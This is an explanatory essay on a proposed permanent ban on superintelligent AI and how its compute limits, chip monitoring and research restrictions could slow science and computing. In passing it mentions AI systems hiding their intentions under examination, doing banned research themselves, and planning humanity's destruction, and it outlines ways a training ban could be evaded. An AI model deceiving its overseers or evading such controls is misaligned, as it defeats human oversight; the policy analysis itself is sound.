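# How a permanent ban on advanced AI could slow science and computing

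## What a permanent AI ban is and how it could slow other fields

A permanent AI ban is a worldwide legal prohibition on developing more capable general AI. It has no end date, and no later government lifts it. Its usual target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that humans could not control such a system, and some expect it would kill everyone. No such ban exists, and few campaigners ask for one in exactly this form.

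It is hard to ban superintelligence without affecting other fields, because none of its ingredients are unique to it. The chips, large computations and research methods used to build very capable AI are also used in weather forecasting, drug research and much ordinary computing. A ban strict enough to work might therefore cause collateral stagnation, which is slower progress in fields the ban does not target, and a permanent ban might make that slowdown permanent.

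### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model's outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), and researchers measure the size of a computation by counting them.

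Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 320 years, or ten thousand of them about twelve days. It would take longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed for long. Anyone who wants to stop training runs of this size can therefore look for buildings that hold thousands of chips.

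Counting operations does not show what they are for. The same data center can be used to train a general-purpose model, which does many unrelated kinds of task, such as a large language model, or a narrow model for one domain, such as protein structure or weather.

### Who wants a ban or a slowdown

Most people who now call for a halt want a conditional one. The best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed early on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and they included five Nobel laureates and public figures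 from both left and right. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo.

The signatories are asking for an indefinite ban, which has no fixed end date but which its supporters mean to lift once stated conditions hold. A short pause, such as the six months that an open letter from the same institute requested in 2023, ends on a set date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has planned a long halt in the most detail. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published an example treaty, the draft agreement, which would limit training and require monitoring of chips.

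In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and, separately, to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations and notes that only a new act of Congress could undo the ban. A later majority could therefore repeal it. The ban would begin in one country, although Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, want the United States to use international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Their summary counts as superintelligence any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This bar is much lower than "substantially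 smarter at all cognitive tasks", so the ban would cover more ordinary systems.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds when it appeared. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. The Senate and House versions were still in committee at that point. President Trump, who could veto the bill, had told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

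The heads of the leading AI companies want something much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, which he hoped would allow perhaps an extra year or two for safety work. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic will start with 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence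 may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control to it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the whole problem is that neither company proposes to stop. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but offers only to slow down slightly.

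### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Hardly anyone proposes a permanent worldwide ban, so the main reason to study one is that a conditional halt might become permanent. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, described this worry in a 2023 essay, *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*. He wrote it for a debate among forecasters and people concerned about AI risk. *Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023) reviewed the debate the following month.

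Barnett put the chance at between 10 and 50% that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market, and that have no fixed, predictable expiry. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per equivalent hour of human thought. The range is his personal judgement, which he supports with precedents rather than a model. It covers any such delay of more than ten years, which is a far weaker condition than a permanent ban.

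Barnett sees several ways a permanent ban could come about. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law from the start. They could keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could make approval so difficult that nobody builds anything, which is roughly how he describes American nuclear power since 1990. Barnett acknowledges that other moratoriums did not last. Scientists and governments soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

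Barnett argues that a ban on AI is more likely to be extended because nobody has an accepted way to show that a new system is safe. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law requires proof of safety, Barnett doubts that companies could supply it within decades, perhaps even centuries. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus, which is a lower standard because scientists often agree on things they cannot prove. But it names no body to declare that a consensus exists and sets no deadline for checking, so the ban would continue for as long as experts disagreed.

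A ban could also stay in place because people fear a sudden jump in AI progress when it is lifted. Alexander explains how this could happen, a problem people in the field call compute overhang. A pause on training does little to stop chips from improving, so when it ends, companies can train on much better hardware than they had when they stopped, and progress that would have come gradually comes all at once. By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so after a twelve-year pause the same budget would buy 16 to 64 times as much. The longer the ban lasts, the larger the jump and the stronger the argument for not lifting it yet. Governments could avoid the overhang by stopping chips from improving at all, but that would slow every other field that depends on better chips.

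Barnett opposes an indefinite pause because he expects its benefits, mainly time for safety research and policy deliberation, to diminish over time while its drawbacks grow. Any country that defied the pause could become enormously rich, and building AI would keep getting cheaper. He concludes that enforcing the pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a world government with the powers of a police state. If such a regime were stable, its inhabitants might over centuries come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, and might never build AI. Barnett considers these permanent scenarios worth mentioning but does not find them particularly plausible.

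Alexander thinks a ban is more likely to fail than to create a police state. He argues that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that voters who dislike AI will stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops. David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, ended up mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe a policy would stay in force indefinitely if everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

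Alexander was only partly reassured, however. He suggested that Californians a century ago would have been surprised that their state could effectively ban housebuilding without a hypercompetent police state. Barnett replied that, unlike a housing ban, which survives exceptions, an AI ban fails if Switzerland alone permits training. Alexander concluded that a pause could "maybe" last for decades. He could imagine rules slowing hardware and methods so much that civilization loses the ability to advance at all before AI can be trained on a laptop. He gave this extreme form of collateral stagnation more weight than a global police state.

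### The argument step by step

The case that a permanent prohibition would hold civilization back needs six claims:

1. Blocking superintelligence requires limits on chips, computation and research.
2. These limits reach other fields.
3. Exemptions for safe uses (carve-outs) do not repair this.
4. The affected fields slow down.
5. The slowdown makes civilization poorer and more fragile.
6. The effect is large beside the risk that the ban removes.

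Each of them can fail. Inspectors may need to watch only the largest data centres, and most scientists would then hardly notice. Alexander answers that training keeps getting cheaper, so authorities must eventually restrict smaller and smaller computers or accept that AI will come. A defender of the ban can reply that only research relevant to general AI has to slow, if enforcement improves faster than evasion.

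Exemptions might work better than critics expect. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the release that accompanied the Statement, says AI tools could help solve pressing problems without superintelligence. If regulators can tell such tools from dangerous ones, a ban would do much less harm to other fields. A field limited by laboratory work, clinical trials or money can also lose computing power and continue at nearly its old pace. Slower growth need not make a society fragile, though economists and philosophers disagree about this.

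No amount of evidence about chips or drug research can settle whether removing the risk from superintelligence justifies slowing other fields. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept that a ban would slow those fields and still want it.

A chain of claims like this is less probable than any single claim in it. If a reader gives each of the six claims a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and most of the claims are matters of degree. Exemptions may repair half the damage, for example, and leave the other half. Stricter rules also make the ban more likely to work and more likely to hurt fields it doesn't target.

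### Collateral stagnation and forgone benefits

People often conflate two losses that a ban could cause. The first is the benefits of advanced AI itself, which a ban gives up deliberately to avoid the danger. These could be enormous if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. The second is collateral stagnation, meaning slower progress in other fields as a side effect of the ban, which even the ban's supporters have every reason to want to reduce.

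A ban's forgone benefits are the losses that would remain even if governments could enforce it so precisely that it stopped more capable general AI and affected nothing else. Its collateral losses are those that such precise enforcement would avoid. For example, if a university group cannot get a permit for the computers it needs to train a model of protein structure, the loss is collateral, because a perfectly targeted ban would not have affected the group.

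By this test, some of the gloomiest statements about a future without AI are about losing the benefits of AI itself. Barnett's essay lists cures for ageing and incomes several orders of magnitude higher, but a magical ban would prevent those too. Alexander puts the chance that a century without AI ends in death or severe decline at more than 50%, largely because he expects AI to arrive in time to rescue civilization from its other troubles. Neither says much about damage to fields outside AI.

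Some losses are hard to classify as intended or unintended. For example, a ban might block a language model that is somewhat better than today's but far short of superintelligence, and that biologists would have used as a research assistant. If lawmakers meant to prohibit all general AI more capable than today's, they gave up this model deliberately, but if they meant to ban only superintelligence, losing it is an unintended side effect.

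## What a ban on superintelligence would restrict

In theory, a law could ban superintelligence without restricting any other AI. Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, has shown American lawmakers a draft bill meant to do this. He adds that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban.

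*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that restricts large training runs, big clusters of chips and new research, which a developer would need to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but that no one can confidently predict these before training. Testing a finished system might be too late, since they define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

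The authors, who work at MIRI, call the numbers in the draft best guesses. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council where either could veto decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal again, under the same title, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July, and still conceded that the political will for it does not exist.

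### Limits on training

Article IV would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. This is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development, and less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by then. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not stop people from running them. The agreement would instead limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from improving them much.

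Training runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP would be legal only with permission. A developer would have to give the technical body the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an official whitelist. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities.

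These limits apply to models of ocean currents as well as chatbots. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. The technical body could grant carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, and these could permit runs above 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory without a carve-out would need the same two approvals as an AI company. It would also have to use whitelisted methods for any run above 10^22 FLOP, even though the article on research lets scientists develop new methods for their own fields.

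A laboratory that exceeded the limits without permission could not argue in its defense that its model was harmless, because the agreement treats any unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Some readers doubt that limits at this level would be enough. When MIRI explained its choice of thresholds on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

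### Which computers the rules cover

Inspectors cannot count the operations in a training run unless they know where the chips are. Article V would therefore require any linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

The figure of 16 fits the limits on training. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so its peak is roughly 1,980 trillion. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half their peak in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then delivers 990 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them deliver about 1.58 × 10^16. The time to reach each threshold is:

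- Monitored Threshold: 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.
- Strict Threshold: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years.

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could cross the lower threshold within about a week, but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the upper one. That would take about 117 days with 100 chips and little more than a day with 10,000. As training becomes more efficient, a limit of 16 chips might not stay low enough, and the authors already mention 8 as a possible replacement.

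Few individuals would come near the limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 of them would take roughly 50 to 160 home computers. But the same summary says 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Many academic groups would therefore be close to the limit and could exceed it by buying one more server.

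The rules would cover any cluster above the limit, whatever its purpose. The drafters' examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips and "every supercomputer". Scher and colleagues see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they would monitor any cluster above the limit that someone could configure to train or run AI. They acknowledge that some military and intelligence data centres would exceed the limit even though their work has nothing to do with AI. A supercomputer used to forecast the weather would also exceed it.

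Monitoring would leave clusters with their owners. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, if inspectors could secure it. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. Their argument is reasonable for a group that trains models or runs routine calculations, but less convincing for one whose computer has to sit beside a microscope or telescope and process the data as they arrive.

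Governments would also have to update a register of covered clusters every 90 days, and moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all the clusters, though an appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

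One clause would have governments try to avoid housing AI chips alongside other kinds of computer hardware, because mixed facilities are harder to check. This would be especially awkward for scientific computing, since many supercomputers combine the two. The authors say separation is not strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

### Making and running chips

Factories could keep making AI chips under the agreement. Article VI would require monitoring of the supply chain, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, from fabrication until each chip reached a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered banning production altogether or destroying existing chips, but rejected both because they think monitoring can work and chips are useful.

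They expect monitoring to have "relatively small spillover effects". The same factories produce chips for smartphones, but inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Few companies would have to change anything, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

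Two other provisions in Article VI could slow computing more. The Executive Council could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to enough to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". This limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Any sale of chip-making equipment, even between member countries, would also need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could block a new factory elsewhere.

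Countries outside the agreement would fare much worse. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as any made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, so a country that refused to join could lose reliable access to ordinary electronics. This is partly intended, since access to chips is meant to be a reason to sign. Members could trade non-AI chips freely among themselves.

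Article VII would let inspectors monitor how owners use their chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, require owners to declare every workload, and rerun some of the work to check the declarations. If they could not confirm that a cluster was following the rules, its owner would have to switch it off, so a scientific centre that had broken no rule might still lose the use of its machine.

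How often this happened would depend on how well verification worked in the early years. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too easy to tamper with for remote monitoring, so each site would need inspectors present or would have to shut down until better methods existed. They estimate that developing secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years. Inspectors could apply lighter checks to clusters that nobody was likely to use for AI.

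The technical body could also limit the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, while chips that run a finished model communicate much less, so slow links would make large training runs impractical but still permit inference. Slow links would also hamper big scientific simulations, which divide one problem among many chips. The body could also limit the number of operations a chip performs per second, which would slow every kind of work on a machine.

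Limits on numerical precision might do less harm to science. AI developers usually train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many physical simulations need 64-bit ones. A supercomputer that could do only high-precision arithmetic would be poor for training AI but still good for much of physics. The draft mentions precision limits as a way to separate AI from other work, but leaves the choice of method to the technical body. The harm to science could therefore be large or almost none, depending on decisions made after the agreement is signed.

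### Restricted research

Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Article VIII therefore directly targets two kinds of AI research. It restricts work on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train, and work on ways to spread training across many places, which would help a developer avoid monitored facilities.

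The other two categories of restricted research are "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". A division of the technical body would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled activities under review, but governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

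A ban would restrict efficient chips because they use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Scher and colleagues also argue that a ban must prevent new ways of manufacturing chips that nobody can track. That would justify a rule against small, concealable factories, but their clause is much wider. It could cover almost any improvement in how leading factories make chips, because AI chips are made with the same processes as many other chips.

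The start of Article VIII narrows this somewhat by limiting the restrictions to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". An engineer who found a better way to etch phone chips could cite this limit, but the regulator could reply that the method is relevant to AI chips and therefore on the list. The draft leaves such disputes to the technical body, whose officials have more to fear from allowing dangerous research than from delaying useful research.

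The article's notes mention other approaches to AI that governments might restrict if they looked likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the connections between nerve cells. Many of the people who do connectomics are neuroscientists with no interest in building AI. The notes also mention work on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently as an example of research that could become restricted.

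To enforce these restrictions, governments would interview researchers in restricted and neighbouring fields, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough to make surveillance plausible. They estimate that the main hardware companies employ around a million people. They suggest that governments could also monitor semiconductor engineers if they were willing to pay for it, though monitoring the companies instead would be cheaper.

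The authors hope that the research limits can be fairly narrow and have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but they offer no estimate to support this. The hope is easiest to believe for the rules on training methods and harder to accept for the two hardware clauses, because a more efficient AI chip is also a better chip for many kinds of scientific work. They say the agreement as a whole would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up some beneficial uses of AI.

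### What would stay legal, and for how long

Most people's use of AI could continue. Companies could run existing models on monitored chips, so today's chatbots would remain available. Article VIII also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and specialised robotics. A biologist could use existing tools and train her own small models without needing permission.

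Whether a treaty can let people keep running existing models depends on when governments sign it. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to control inference as well as training, and use more invasive methods. Companies already use new models to build their successors, which is why Amodei recommends a waiting period. A treaty signed today might therefore have to restrict some uses of existing models that the 2025 draft would have allowed.

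Scher and colleagues want an indefinite ban that lasts until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest the world might know this point had come if safety researchers had years of success behind them, experts agreed that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project to build superintelligence. They describe these conditions as open to debate.

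None of the conditions appears in the treaty articles. The agreement "shall be of unlimited duration" (Article XV), and amendments require consensus on the Executive Council. The restrictions would remain if China or the United States alone disagreed, even if every condition were met. Member countries would hold a review conference every three years, but it could not lift the ban by itself. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

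The text would therefore make it easy for a conditional ban to become permanent, which is what worried Barnett. The greater concern in the text is that the ban might end too soon, because a country cheats or leaders come to fear a secret project more than an open race.

### How other drafts compare

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an older and much shorter proposal. All three set the ban at 10^24 FLOP but differ in what else they restrict.

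| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, plus a ban on owning or using such models |
| Supervised training | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; US and Chinese inspectors must approve | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; no reply in 30 days counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP; developers must show safeguards |
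| Further training of older models | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | No separate limit |
| Chip clusters | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments report large concentrations; no size given |
| Chip production | Monitoring, with an optional annual cap | Monitoring, no annual cap | No specific limit |
| Research | Limits on general AI methods and chips; specific applications exempt | Wider limits on AI methods, plus chips; no general exemption for applications | No ban |
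| Carve-outs for safe uses | Technical body grants them; the US or China can veto | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | None named |

The book's treaty has a clear advantage for a scientist who wants to train a medium-sized model, because the run is automatically approved if the regulator doesn't make a decision within 30 days or give notice that it needs longer. Under the draft agreement, the run can't start until both inspectors sign, so a slow office or a dispute between the US and China could delay a project that nobody thinks is dangerous.

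The book's treaty is the stricter of the two on research. It restricts work on any AI paradigm beyond machine learning, even one that seems unlikely to lead to superintelligence. It also restricts improvements to frontier methods that only make models more efficient to use. It lacks the other treaty's sentence exempting research on specific applications, so a team working on medical AI would have a weaker defence if a regulator objected to its methods.

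Miotti's treaty would leave most computing unrestricted, with no limit on cluster size and no rules on chip design. An international agency could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build superintelligence safely. But the treaty would prohibit people from possessing or using any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including dozens that already exist. Compared with the draft agreement, it would affect chip designers much less but could do more harm to a hospital that relies on a large language model.

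## Why the restrictions might have to tighten over time

All three treaties would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but that limit would not stay safe if AI methods kept improving, which is called algorithmic progress. Regulators could probably ignore this progress during a six-month pause. Over fifty years, however, it might make models below the limit as dangerous as those the treaties were meant to stop, and regulators would then have to lower the limit.

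### How fast the limit would fall

Suppose that methods improve by a factor g every year, so that a model which needs 10^24 FLOP today needs 10^24 ÷ g next year. If T0 is the largest training run that is safe now, the largest safe run after t years is:

T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t

If the safe limit falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln F ÷ ln g years to fall by a factor of F. At 3x a year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, a developer could train a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today with 10^22 FLOP, an amount the draft agreement lets anyone use without telling the authorities.

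The largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. If a dangerous model needs a third of the computation, a third of the chips can train it in the same time. At 3x a year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one H100 in about 2.5 years. A high-end gaming PC has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so the limit would reach these machines a year or two later. Ordinary home computers are much weaker, so it would reach them later still.

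| Improvement in methods per year | Safe run falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Safe cluster falls from 16 H100s to one | Safe cluster falls to one high-end gaming PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60x | 1.1 years | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |
| 3x | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 1.4x | 14 years | 8 years | 12 to 15 years |
| 1.1x | 48 years | 29 years | 41 to 53 years |

The formula assumes that the first limit is only just safe. Scher and colleagues say they chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer for better methods. If danger begins at ten times that level, regulators could keep the limit unchanged for about two years if methods improve 3x a year, or about 24 years if they improve 1.1x a year.

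Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would therefore let the head of the technical body immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. Any such change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

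### Cheaper chips

Better methods reduce the number of operations that a dangerous model needs, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Cheaper chips let more people break a given FLOP limit, though they do not make the limit itself less safe.

If the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, the money that buys a high-end gaming PC today would buy as much capacity as 16 H100s in roughly 11 to 22 years, even if methods never improved. A rule written for data centres and university servers would then also cover some household computers. Regulators could raise the cluster limit to exempt them, but many more people could then train large models in secret. If methods also improved 3x a year, the combined effect would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of about 3.8 to 4.2 each year.

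A growing stock of chips would also let a cheating country catch up faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries whose computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. In the model, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumes development when the pause begins. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has many more chips for research. Its rival then has less time to respond, so deterring a secret project requires spending more on monitoring.

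In Gan's main example, both countries gain enough to justify the cost of this monitoring only until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. The draft agreement's optional cap on chip production would slow the process, but it would also leave less computing power for everyone else.

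### Other ways a compute limit erodes

Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the draft agreement, is a different person from Matthew Barnett, who wrote about indefinite pauses. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year. He includes it in a list of four developments that could make a training limit ineffective:

- **Distributed training:** Developers could train one model across many small clusters, each of them legal. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.
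- **Algorithmic progress:** Dangerous models would need less computation, so regulators would have to lower the training limit and monitor smaller clusters.
- **New paradigms and inference scaling:** A new kind of AI might need far less training. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not prevent.
- **Failed research restrictions:** Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, governments could run secret programmes, or AI systems could do the research themselves.

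Barnett thinks it would be difficult to reverse distributed training or failed research restrictions, and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or new paradigms. Governments can find and close a hidden data centre, but they cannot make people forget a published method. He thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also warns that there are no clear points of no return, so governments might not notice they had waited too long.

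A single violation could force governments to tighten the rules all at once. Barnett notes that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If someone trained a dangerous model and copies leaked, governments would have to monitor the small machines that could run it, even if training still required a huge data centre.

### Suppressing research or monitoring more computers

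As methods and chips improve, governments that want to keep a ban effective can try to stop the improvement, monitor smaller and smaller computers, or do some of both. The less they slow the improvement, the smaller the computers they would have to monitor.

Scher and colleagues would rather restrict research than monitor consumer computers, which they doubt is feasible and consider morally undesirable. Even their starting limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. They expect governments to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

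Research can be even harder to detect than a small cluster. Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, which is enough to develop many new training methods. Governments would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of companies' code, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, checks on who uses chip-design tools, and sting operations. Some of these are not ready to use, and Scher concedes that others may be undesirable.

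Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the yearly rate of progress, measured as ln g, fell in proportion to effort, progress of 3x a year would slow to about 1.12x with a tenth of the effort and 1.01x with a hundredth. The safe limit would then take 42 years to fall a hundredfold in the first case and 419 years in the second.

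Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers who lose most of their resources can keep their best projects. Gan assumes that progress depends on the square root of the computation researchers use. If the same were true of effort, a 90% cut would slow progress by only about two-thirds, and the hundredfold fall would take 13 years. With a 99% cut, it would take 42 years. Even a very successful crackdown might therefore postpone the tightening by only a few decades.

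Limits on hardware research would slow computing in general. The alternative, wider monitoring, would burden small laboratories and eventually households.

### Whether methods would keep improving without large experiments

The estimates of 3x to 60x a year come from a period when AI companies were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. If new methods depend on larger runs, a ban that limits computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and regulators would have less reason to keep tightening the rules.

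Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with an earlier estimate, also the source of the 3x figure, that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, produced a gain of only 7.9x. When they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total for small models was still below 100x.

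To look for the missing gains, they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023 gave an advantage of 352x. At that scale, they could account for a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better way to divide computation between model size and data, and the benefits of both changes depend on scale.

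For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that methods may have improved just 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35x a year. At that rate, the safe limit would take 15 years to fall a hundredfold. They conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

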